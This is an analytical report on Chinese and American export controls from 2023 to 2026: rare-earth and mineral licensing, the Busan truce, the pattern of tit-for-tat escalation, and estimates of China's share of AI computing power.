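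The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) provides for single-item and general licences. A single-item licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but only exporters with a compliance system and regular customers qualify. Applicants submit the contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents certifying who will use the goods and for what. The end user promises not to change that use or pass the goods on without MOFCOM's permission.

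MOFCOM has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. Time spent on expert opinions and site visits does not count toward the limit, and there is no limit if the State Council, China's cabinet, has to approve the export.

The same regulation bars Chinese companies from accepting export-control inspections by a foreign government without MOFCOM's consent. American officials who want to inspect H200s in a Chinese data centre therefore need Beijing's agreement.

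### Gallium, germanium and the ban on sales to the United States

China's commerce ministry announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, for graphite that October and for antimony in August 2024, according to the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert. The licensing rules apply to every destination, so a Chinese company needs a licence to ship gallium to Germany or the United States.

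On 3 December 2024, a day after the American package of controls on chipmaking machines and memory, MOFCOM imposed controls aimed specifically at the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. It also rules out, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States, including to civilian buyers, and orders stricter checks on graphite. The phrase "in principle" leaves MOFCOM room for exceptions, much like BIS's presumption of denial.

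The notice also bans anyone of any nationality from passing the restricted Chinese goods on to an American buyer. Thomson Reuters considered this kind of re-export ban new to Chinese rules. A trader in Belgium who resold Chinese germanium to an American lens maker would have broken Chinese law, although China could do little to the trader beyond cutting off future supplies.

### The April 2025 licences

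MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) placed export controls on seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, with immediate effect and for all destinations: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls cover their metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, as well as sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal whose atoms a chipmaking machine knocks loose to coat a wafer with a thin film.

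Magnets need an export licence if they are made of samarium and cobalt, or if they are neodymium magnets containing any amount of terbium or dysprosium. These are the heat-resistant magnets used in car motors, industrial machinery and weapons. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the control list, so neodymium magnets without heavy rare earths can be exported without a licence. The list has no entry for finished products that contain a magnet, so their exporters are unsure whether they need a licence.

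The April rules apply to goods leaving China, but MOFCOM soon tried to influence what happened to them afterwards. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, relays South Korean press reports that Beijing wrote to manufacturers in South Korea that depended on Chinese rare earths. Beijing reportedly told them to stop selling equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors.

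### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published six notices, four of them jointly with Chinese customs. One added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled rare earths, which would have brought the total to twelve of the seventeen. Others covered lithium batteries and their materials, superhard materials, and the ores, chemicals and equipment that rare-earth plants use. Notice 62 required a licence to share Chinese methods of mining, separating or recycling rare earths or of making magnets, including through joint research or by taking a job abroad.

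MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) alarmed foreign companies most, because it required them to apply to Beijing before shipping certain goods between two countries outside China. It covered goods in three situations:

- The product is a listed magnet or sputtering target, or a part containing such a magnet, and listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of its value.
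- A company outside China made the material or product with Chinese rare-earth technology. The law firm White & Case reads this as applying wherever the ore came from.
- The material or product itself came from China.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications involving foreign military users, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. It would also refuse those involving companies on its control list or watchlist, or subsidiaries in which a listed company owned at least 50 percent. The watchlist is for buyers who fail to cooperate with checks on how they use Chinese goods.

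The notice instead prescribed case-by-case review for exports used to develop or produce logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, or the machines and materials for making either. The same review applied to exports for AI research with potential military uses. MOFCOM did not define such AI or set a threshold comparable to TPP. An applicant selling magnets for data-centre cooling fans could not have told from the notice whether the magnets fell into the AI category.

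White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls the October rules MOFCOM's first use of its export controls beyond China's borders. But the December 2024 notice had already threatened foreigners who passed on Chinese minerals. The October rules added a requirement that foreigners apply for licences, including for goods they had made themselves.

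### A magnet order under the October rule

Suppose a German company makes neodymium magnets with Chinese dysprosium and sells them to a Dutch company that builds positioning motors for chipmaking machines. A kilogram of magnets costs $100 and contains 20 grams of dysprosium. Both figures are invented for this example, but the price of dysprosium is real.

The German company first works out whether it crosses the 0.1 percent threshold. Neodymium does not count because it is not a listed material. Twenty grams of dysprosium corresponds to about 23 grams of dysprosium oxide, worth $5.49 at the 2025 price of $239 per kilogram. That is 5.5 percent of the magnets' price, or 55 times the threshold. To stay below the threshold, the company could use only about a third of a gram of dysprosium per kilogram of magnet, too little to protect the magnets from heat.

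The company therefore needs a Chinese licence to ship from Germany to the Netherlands. It sends MOFCOM the contract, the technical description and the end-user documents, and the Chinese version is authoritative. If a company on MOFCOM's blacklist owns half of the Dutch buyer, MOFCOM will in principle refuse. If the motors are for machines that make 14-nanometre chips, MOFCOM reviews the application case by case. Even if it grants the licence, MOFCOM learns which machine maker buys which magnets from whom, which is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

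The German company also has to send a declaration with the magnets, telling the Dutch company that it may need its own Chinese licence to export what it makes from them. The Dutch company then repeats the calculation for its own product. A motor with one kilogram of these magnets crosses the threshold if it sells for less than about $5,500. A $200 million lithography machine would cross it only if it contained $200,000 worth of the listed materials, the value of more than 800 kilograms of dysprosium oxide. The rule would therefore have affected magnets, cheaper motors and spare parts far more than finished machines. ASML was nonetheless preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives, according to an anonymous source cited by Geopolitechs.

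A German company that bought its dysprosium from Lynas in Malaysia would avoid the controls on Chinese materials, but it would still need a licence if it made its magnets with Chinese sintering technology.

### The American models

MOFCOM defended the October rule as "an internationally common practice", according to *Ministry of Commerce*, from the trade publisher Shanghai Metals Market. Much of the rule resembled American export controls. The clauses correspond as follows.

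| Subject | Chinese rule, October 2025 | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content in foreign goods | 0.1% of value | usually more than 25% of value, 10% for a few embargoed countries, no minimum for some goods |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | rare-earth technology | foreign direct product rule |
| Half-owned companies | subsidiaries of one listed parent | affiliates rule, which adds up the stakes of several listed owners |
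| Advanced logic chips | 14 nm or below, case by case | 14 or 16 nm or below, presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories |
| Advanced storage memory | 256 layers or more, case by case | 128 layers or more, presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories |
| Help from citizens | licence to assist foreign rare-earth production | licence to assist advanced Chinese chip factories |

The Chinese and American controls differ less in reach than the 250-fold gap between China's content threshold and the usual, higher American one suggests. Rare earths make up so little of most products' cost that a 25 percent threshold would have covered almost no products, while American components can easily make up a quarter of a machine's value.

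The Chinese ownership rule and the American affiliates rule both use a 50 percent threshold, but they differ in scope. The Chinese text refers only to subsidiaries of a single parent, so it would not cover a buyer whose blacklisted owners reach 50 percent only when their stakes are combined. White & Case also reads the Chinese rule as covering only the goods in Notice 61, whereas the American rule extends to affiliates the restrictions on everything a listed company might buy from American suppliers.

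The largest difference is that BIS sorts countries into groups and exempts allies from some rules, while MOFCOM's notice had no such exemptions for friendly countries. A shipment from Germany to the Netherlands needed the same permission as one from Japan to Texas. That would have made the Chinese system more burdensome for countries outside the dispute, and more useful to Beijing for pressuring them.

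### What is in force in December 2026

After the Busan meeting, MOFCOM suspended the October package but kept the April licensing requirements. Its suspension order, *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025), lists only the six October notices. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that MOFCOM has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule runs to the same date.

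| Measure | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences of 2023 and 2024 | gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, to all countries | in force |
| Notice 46 (2024), first clause | all dual-use items to American military users or for military uses | in force |
| Notice 46 (2024), second clause | gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
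| Notice 18 (April 2025) | seven rare earths and magnets containing certain of them, to all countries | in force, never suspended |
| Notices 55 to 58 (October 2025) | five more rare earths, processing equipment, batteries, superhard materials | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 61 (October 2025) | foreign goods with Chinese rare earths or technology | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 62 (October 2025) | rare-earth know-how | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
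| Blacklisting of June 2026 | all dual-use items to ten American companies | took effect 22 June 2026, no end date |

Most of the October package never took effect. Notices 55 to 58 were due to start on 8 November 2025, but MOFCOM suspended them the day before. The content and technology tests for foreign goods were not due to start until 1 December. Only the rules on know-how and on re-exporting Chinese-made goods took effect, and they were in force for about four weeks.

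Since April 2025, China has continuously required a licence to export dysprosium and terbium, the rare earths that carmakers and arms makers need most. Reports that it has "suspended its rare-earth controls" are therefore wrong about these two metals. The suspension of Notice 62 also leaves restrictions on Chinese technology in place. According to Geopolitechs, China banned exports of its separation and magnet-making technology in December 2023 under a separate catalogue, which the suspension order does not mention.

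The suspension of China's ban on civilian sales of gallium and the other metals to the United States has its own timetable. MOFCOM's latest extension of it runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on military sales stayed in place throughout. Suspending a measure rather than repealing it makes retaliation easy. Beijing could have brought back the gallium ban by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

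### Licensing in practice

Reuters reviewed more than 200 questions about export-control compliance that exporters had posted publicly to MOFCOM since 2019. Its findings, published by Inside Retail, show that the licences suddenly became a problem for ordinary manufacturers. Exporters posted 43 questions from 2019 to 2024 and 135 in 2025 alone. About 16 percent of the 2025 posts were complaints, for instance about delayed shipments, and the rate of complaints nearly doubled in early 2026.

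Many of the questions came from companies outside the arms trade, such as makers of pill boxes, printed billboards and optical glass. They asked whether containing a small magnet made their product a controlled item. The regulation requires MOFCOM to respond promptly to exporters who are unsure. MOFCOM did respond, but its answers were formulaic and never confirmed whether a particular product needed a licence. A cautious exporter has to apply anyway or drop the order. One who ships without a licence risks having customs hold the goods and being fined five to ten times the value of the sale.

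The vague answers may be a deliberate tactic, since uncertainty restrains exports without any formal refusal, but a lack of staff could also explain them. Reuters found 45 MOFCOM posts in the year's civil-service examination that could involve export controls, up from 11 in both 2022 and 2023. China had introduced or expanded controls 29 times since October 2020, and the increase in posts suggests that the ministry is trying to catch up. The review cannot establish which explanation is right, because exporters also ask provincial offices in private, and the public questions do not show how many licences MOFCOM grants or refuses.

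General licences would reduce the paperwork. China agreed at Busan to issue them for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American end users and their suppliers worldwide, according to the American account quoted by the law firm Pillsbury. But MOFCOM can still suspend or revoke a general licence if it decides that circumstances have changed, and holders have to keep reporting where the goods go.

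### The blacklisting of MP Materials and USA Rare Earth

On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM put ten American companies on its control list. Eight work mainly in defence, drones or aerospace. The other two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American efforts to do without Chinese rare earths. MP Materials owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth is developing a mine in Texas and a magnet factory in Oklahoma. Unless MOFCOM makes an exception, Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items to any of the ten companies, and no one in any country may pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin to them.

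Kok (2026) reports in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* that observers saw the move as largely symbolic. Chen Bo of the East Asian Institute told Kok that the listed companies depend little on China. MP Materials used to sell its output only to the Chinese company Shenghe, but the Pentagon became its largest shareholder in July 2025.

SMM's *China Hits Back* predicts more damage because the two companies will lose Chinese processing chemicals and technical help, which could raise MP Materials' costs and delay USA Rare Earth's magnet factory. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, focuses more on the risk to suppliers elsewhere. A Malaysian or Australian company that uses Chinese inputs now has to consider whether it could lose them by selling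 to MP Materials. Neither American company had reported any disruption when FDD published its analysis, but that was only two days after the listing, which was too soon to tell which analysis was right.

FDD also declared the truce on minerals over, but the extensions in November contradict that. MOFCOM had suspended particular notices and kept its general power to blacklist, so it could punish individual companies without ending the truce. If Notice 61 came back into force, its ownership rule would also block sales to the two companies' subsidiaries of the goods the notice covers.

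### Beijing's reasons

China justifies its controls in much the same terms as the United States does. CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025) reports that MOFCOM cited national security and international non-proliferation obligations when it introduced the April 2025 licences. In October, MOFCOM complained that foreign companies had processed Chinese rare earths and passed them on for military use. This concern is plausible, since samarium-cobalt magnets go into missiles and few governments would willingly supply a rival's weapons factories. It is also consistent with China's concessions at Busan, where China suspended its ban on civilian sales of gallium to the United States but kept the ban on military sales.

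MOFCOM's statements give reason to doubt that this is the main motive. According to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), a spokesperson said the June 2026 blacklisting was both a matter of non-proliferation and "in response to" the Pentagon's expanded list of Chinese military companies. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a spokesman tied the October package to both the American affiliates rule and military diversion. The preamble of Notice 61 cites only national security and "national interests", omitting the non-proliferation obligations that MOFCOM had cited in December 2024 and April 2025.

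The suspensions are even harder to reconcile with a non-proliferation policy. In November 2025, MOFCOM suspended its plan to require licences for magnets made abroad, for example in Germany, with Chinese dysprosium. It did so in return for American concessions, although any danger these magnets posed to China in October presumably remained. The same objection applies to Washington's decision to let Nvidia seek licences for the H200.

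Some of the controls also serve industrial policy. According to Geopolitechs, Cheng Hui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, defended the limits on know-how partly as a way to keep China at the top of the global value chain. That aim gives Beijing a reason to keep restricting separation technology even if the United States dropped its chip controls.

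## How each side's controls provoke the other's

On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking machines and memory chips, and the next day China banned gallium exports to the United States. Exchanges like this are the main evidence that one side's controls provoke the other's. Their timing can mislead, however, because governments also impose controls for reasons that have little to do with the other side's latest move.

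### Four reasons to impose a control

- Retaliation punishes something the other side has already done, and would not have happened otherwise.
- A bargaining control is there to be given up. The government that imposes it wants something and will lift the control in exchange.
- Deterrence relies on a control that a government could impose but holds back. Once it has to impose the control, deterrence has failed.
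- Industrial policy would have happened anyway, because it protects producers at home. Some American security rules resemble it in this respect, since officials planned them long before the event that seemed to set them off.

Officials tend to cite national security in all four cases, so what later happens to a control is often better evidence of its purpose than what they say. A retaliatory control should end when the action that provoked it ends, and a bargaining control should end when the other side makes a concession in return. A control meant as industrial policy should stay in place even after both. The purpose can also change, as when a government keeps a retaliatory control because it has become useful in negotiations.

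A fast response from China is weaker evidence than it seems that the other side's controls provoked it. No ministry drafts controls on dozens of products overnight, so if China responds within a day, its officials must have had the text ready. Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China made this point to a US congressional commission. In *Security Holism*, Combs (2025) writes that China's early responses took months because it was still building its licensing system, while later ones took a day or two, probably because China had them ready and was waiting for a suitable trigger.

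| First move | Answer | Gap | What the answer mostly was |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | 9 months | deterrence |
| US chip rules tightened, 17 October 2023 | Chinese licences for graphite | 3 days | unclear |
| US controls on machines and memory, 2 December 2024 | Chinese ban on gallium and other materials for the US | 1 day | retaliation |
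| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | retaliation, later deterrence |
| Rare-earth shortage, May 2025 | US controls on chip-design software and ethane | weeks | bargaining |
| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Chinese package on rare earths and batteries | 10 days | retaliation and bargaining |
| Chinese package, 9 October 2025 | US threat of 100% tariffs and software controls | 1 day | bargaining |
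| Pentagon list expanded, June 2026 | Chinese blacklisting of ten US companies | 2 weeks | retaliation |
| US remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Chinese warning, no new control by early December | 1 day | deterrence |

### From gallium licences to the December 2024 ban

China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium in 2023, three days after the Dutch government announced limits on ASML's exports. Combs treats the licensing as retaliation for the American-led chip controls, since both metals go into semiconductors. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* implies otherwise, calling the December 2024 ban the first Chinese mineral restriction imposed in direct response to restrictions on advanced technology. The 2023 rules let Beijing refuse any buyer, but they applied equally to every country, which makes them closer to a warning than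 a punishment.

China's graphite export licences of October 2023 are harder to classify as a response to US controls. They came three days after BIS closed the loophole that had let Nvidia sell the H800 to China. But the European Union had opened an investigation into Chinese electric cars on 4 October, and graphite matters more to car batteries than to chips. That December's ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology is easier to classify. Combs lists it as protection for Chinese industry, and the Busan truce left it in place.

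In late 2024 Beijing began issuing warnings more openly. China's commerce ministry held talks about its new export control system with Japan in October and South Korea in November. Combs takes the ministry's accounts of these talks to mean that China would retaliate against provocations, such as Japan joining further American chip controls.

The ban of 3 December 2024 is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. It was the first Chinese mineral control aimed only at the United States. At a press conference the same day, MOFCOM officials accused Washington of having "abused export control measures" and of listing Chinese companies "for suppression and containment". The notice itself, translated in CSET's *MOFCOM Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), mentions only China's security and interests and its international obligations.

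### April 2025, when the trigger was a tariff

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, China's commerce ministry publicly signalled that it was ready to impose more mineral controls. Trump still imposed an additional 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods on 1 February. Three days later, China began requiring licences to export tungsten, indium and three other metals. It extended the requirement to seven rare earths on 4 April, two days after Trump announced far larger tariffs.

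Combs explains that Beijing answered tariffs with mineral controls because China sells much more to the United States than it buys, so it loses more if both sides charge the same tariff. Mineral controls offset that disadvantage at little cost to Chinese companies. The timing also supports the view that tariffs triggered the controls, since two rounds of tariffs were followed by two rounds of mineral licensing requirements in nine weeks.

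The tariffs were probably not the whole reason for China's April controls. Combs notes that the controls hit defence and aerospace harder than ordinary industry, which fits a dispute about military technology better than a response to tariffs on goods in general. Beijing also kept the licences after the two governments cut most of the new tariffs in Geneva on 12 May. It can now slow shipments or speed them up without publishing anything, so what began as retaliation also serves as a deterrent.

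This complicates the argument that chip and mineral controls provoke each other. The chip dispute may have led China to build its licensing system sooner, although China first drafted its export control law in 2017. But if a tariff alone can trigger a rare-earth cutoff, abolishing every chip control would not protect American carmakers from one.

### May and June 2025

In mid-May the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. Chinese customs still recorded some magnet exports that month, though far fewer than a year earlier, so CSIS goes too far in reporting that China stopped rare-earth exports to all countries after the guidance. The guidance also may not have caused the drop. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a licence, so a company that applied in the first week of April could not count on an answer until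 about the second week of June. Exports would have been very low in May even without the guidance.

Washington responded by requiring licences for chip-design software and for ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS sees no clear national security reason for controlling ethane, but the control gave Washington leverage because Chinese plastics makers buy ethane from the United States. Bargaining is the only one of the four reasons that fits, and the outcome is consistent with it. In June the two sides made a deal in which China promised to issue rare-earth licences, and Washington lifted the new controls within weeks of imposing them. CSIS says that Washington also agreed to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, and at least implied that it would hold back new export controls.

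Unlike ethane, the H20 was already restricted when the rare-earth shortage became acute. The government had restricted it in April on the grounds that it was too useful to Chinese AI developers. Two months later it was part of a trade deal, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that other security controls were negotiable too.

From 2022 to early 2025, Washington tightened its chip rules on its own schedule, not in response to Chinese mineral controls, and Beijing reacted. In May 2025, Chinese mineral controls began to provoke American controls as well.

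### The affiliates rule and the October package

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in September 2025. On September 29, BIS published the affiliates rule, mainly to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Beijing saw it as a breach of faith. A MOFCOM spokesperson, quoted in *China defends rare earth export controls*, complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions within 20 days of the Madrid talks and that the affiliates rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. If CSIS is right that the June promise was only implicit, both governments could believe they were keeping to the deal, since American officials could see the rule as enforcement of old restrictions and Chinese officials could see it as a new one.

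China announced its package ten days later, on 9 October. The Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025) presents it as a refinement of the export control system, prompted by the military uses of rare earths. Mayer Brown noted that another ministry statement linked it to the affiliates rule. The notices' effective dates suggest that Beijing also wanted leverage in negotiations. Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet in South Korea at the end of October, and the most disruptive parts were set to begin on 8 November and 1 December. If Beijing had only wanted to punish, it would have had little reason to wait. In April, its licence requirements had applied from the day the ministry announced them.

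Trump replied on 10 October by threatening 100 percent tariffs and export controls on all critical software, starting on 1 November, which left time for the meeting. Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reports that MOFCOM accused Washington of "typical double standards". Four days later the ministry softened its tone. Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025) reports that it ruled out dismantling its controls but promised to approve most applications, to reassure European as well as American buyers.

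### The Busan truce and the summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China announced its October package. Washington suspended the affiliates rule, and China suspended the package and, soon afterwards, its ban on civilian sales of gallium and similar materials to the United States. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees and Chinese measures against particular American companies, but not the main chip controls or the rare-earth licences of April 2025. Either government can end its suspensions or let them lapse, so officials have to negotiate again before every deadline.

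Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and plan a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, and both attended a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. As Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). They had not reached one, and Bessent complained that China was meeting its pledge to buy soybeans but not its pledge on other farm goods.

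Both sides formally extended their suspensions in November, after a video call between negotiators on the 6th. China's list included tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 other companies (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The suspension of the gallium ban runs until 27 January, so if the rest of the truce lapsed on 10 January, American companies could still buy Chinese gallium for another 17 days, unless Beijing decided otherwise.

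The truce did not stop smaller exchanges. In early June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies to its list of firms it believes help China's military. On 22 June China blacklisted MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and eight other American companies. MOFCOM said it was responding to an "egregious act", according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026), so the blacklisting was almost certainly retaliation.

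Analysts disagree about the scale of the blacklisting. FDD calls it a deliberate escalation, noting that Beijing chose the two companies that had received the most federal money for rare-earth independence. Most of the analysts who spoke to Kok thought it was measured. China also barred its government agencies from buying from 46 American firms, but these included subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and American law already forbids such companies to sell weapons to China. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore, noted that Beijing had spared Nvidia and other large chipmakers. Dylan Loh, who studies Chinese foreign policy, thought China could hardly have avoided responding but did not want to seem "severely escalatory". The later extensions of the truce support the analysts who saw restraint. But FDD is right about the choice of targets, with which China showed Washington that it could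 go after America's replacement rare-earth suppliers as well as its weapons makers.

### November 2026

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November, the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response and that the administration was divided over chip sales. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the rule as long awaited and as a way for the department to push back against criticism, so it was not a response to anything China had just done. The Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections, which strengthened members of Congress who wanted tighter controls.

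Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive added to the pressure, because he had been the most prominent American advocate of selling chips to China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related products there, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Trump then lobbied for Huang to return as chief executive, and he did. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing would take this as proof that Trump still believed in selling technology to China.

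China's first response was verbal. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium ban.

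Chinese experts gave several reasons for Beijing's restraint. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China would wait to see how the new curbs affected its companies. Xi also has a Communist Party congress to prepare for in 2027. Waiting does Beijing little harm for now, since data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain licences.

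### Whether trading controls away weakens them

CSIS argues that Washington is destroying the credibility of its export controls by negotiating over them in trade talks, where governments used to change controls when the security threat changed. If Washington drops a supposedly vital restriction in return for rare earths, allies will doubt that the next one is about security, and may fear being left exposed when Washington reverses course. Foreign customers will also have more reason to design American parts out of their products.

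Credibility here means both that others believe the stated reason for a control and that they believe a government will carry out its threats and keep its promises. Bargaining over the H20 clearly damaged the first kind. But bargaining can strengthen the second, because a threat only works as leverage if the other side expects relief when it complies. On this view, the November rule may have done more harm than the June 2025 deal, since Beijing thought it had already made concessions in exchange for restraint.

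The events of 2026 only partly support CSIS's argument. CSIS wrote that bargaining had effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China. The November rule ended that pause, so Washington could still tighten controls during a truce, though it took an election defeat and a crisis at Nvidia to bring the rule out. Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act fits CSIS's prediction about allies, but the Dutch object mainly to American jurisdiction over their companies, and would probably do so even if Washington had never bargained with its controls. If Washington gives up the remote-access rule in January in exchange for farm purchases or minerals, CSIS's case will be much stronger.

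### Whose leverage lasts longer

Camba asks whose leverage would last longer if both sides used it to the full, and compares them on five criteria.

| Criterion | Rare earths, according to Camba | Chips, according to Camba |
|---|---|---|
| Durability: does the pressure last? | strongest at first, then new mines and refineries open | lasts, because China cannot absorb the know-how |
| Replaceability: can the target find substitutes? | yes, though slowly for heavy rare earths | not at the frontier |
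| Precision: can the user choose whom to hurt? | poor, since Chinese manufacturers suffer too | good, through performance thresholds |
| Feedback: does use strengthen or weaken it? | weakens it by prompting rival investment | strengthens it, as Chinese purchases fund better American chips |
| Sustainability: can the user keep it up? | pollution and rising costs get in the way | deep American capital markets help |

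One year is too short to judge durability, because Camba expects the new refineries to matter only by the early 2030s. The claim about precision already looks weak. China aimed its December 2024 ban at one country, its January 2026 controls at Japan and its June 2026 blacklist at ten companies. As evidence that Chinese manufacturers suffer, Camba cites a 40 percent rise in the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, but those metals were not under export control. An export ban would normally leave more metal for domestic buyers, unless traders hoarded it.

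The feedback argument requires China to keep buying American chips. When Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments, it lost that revenue, and Chinese developers gained a reason to adapt their software to domestic chips. The reversals over the H20 and H200 also showed that American policy has been less steady than Camba's account of sustainability suggests. The United States may keep its technical lead for many years, but it has to keep a policy in place to get leverage from that lead.

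How quickly controls take effect matters, as well as how long they last. Rare-earth shortages brought Washington to a deal within weeks in 2025. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Global Times, estimates that Chinese companies could keep their current AI services running on existing H20s and H200s for six to twelve months. Chen expects more difficulty when they need to expand their clusters to train the next generation of models. China could therefore win concessions with rare-earth controls that weaken before the American chip controls have their full effect. Camba accepts that Beijing's threats won it the suspension of the affiliates rule.

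### Escalation or restraint

Mutual vulnerability led the two governments to escalate until October 2025 and has mostly led them to hold back since, probably because each learned what the other could do. Both first experienced a serious cutoff of rare earths or chip-design software between the spring of 2025 and their meeting in Busan, and neither has since brought back the controls it suspended.

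China's restraint is selective. In June 2026 it blacklisted ten companies in response to a Pentagon list that had few direct effects on trade, but in November it only issued a warning over a rule that threatened Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres. Fear of mutual damage cannot by itself explain the difference. The summits, Xi's domestic calendar and Trump's support for chip sales probably also played a part, and these could change quickly.

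One side's controls often provoke the other's, but not automatically. Even when the two sides have shown restraint, the main chip controls and the April 2025 licences have stayed in force. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, due to finish by the end of 2026, could lead to new tariffs, and Congress may pass the chip restrictions in the defence bill at about the same time. Either could give Beijing a reason to let its suspensions expire in January.

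## How much computing power the chip controls have denied China

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a twentieth of the world's leading AI computing power. Including chips they rented abroad or bought from smugglers, they could use roughly an eighth. Yet their best models trail the best American ones by only about half a year. People who disagree about whether the chip controls work are often using different comparisons.

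Researchers usually add up different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The unit is better for comparing chips used in training than chips used to run finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. The unit is also based on manufacturers' specifications, which Chinese chips may not meet.

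### Chips that Chinese companies own

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total computing power of the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, a smaller share than in earlier years. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch, a research group, estimated how many chips had been sold and divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

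Epoch left out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. The last omission makes little difference, because by ChinaTalk's count those designers had sold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the world total.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method and gives China a larger share. From customs records and estimates of Chinese production, it reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Because this method tracks shipments across borders rather than company purchases, it may count some of the smuggled chips.

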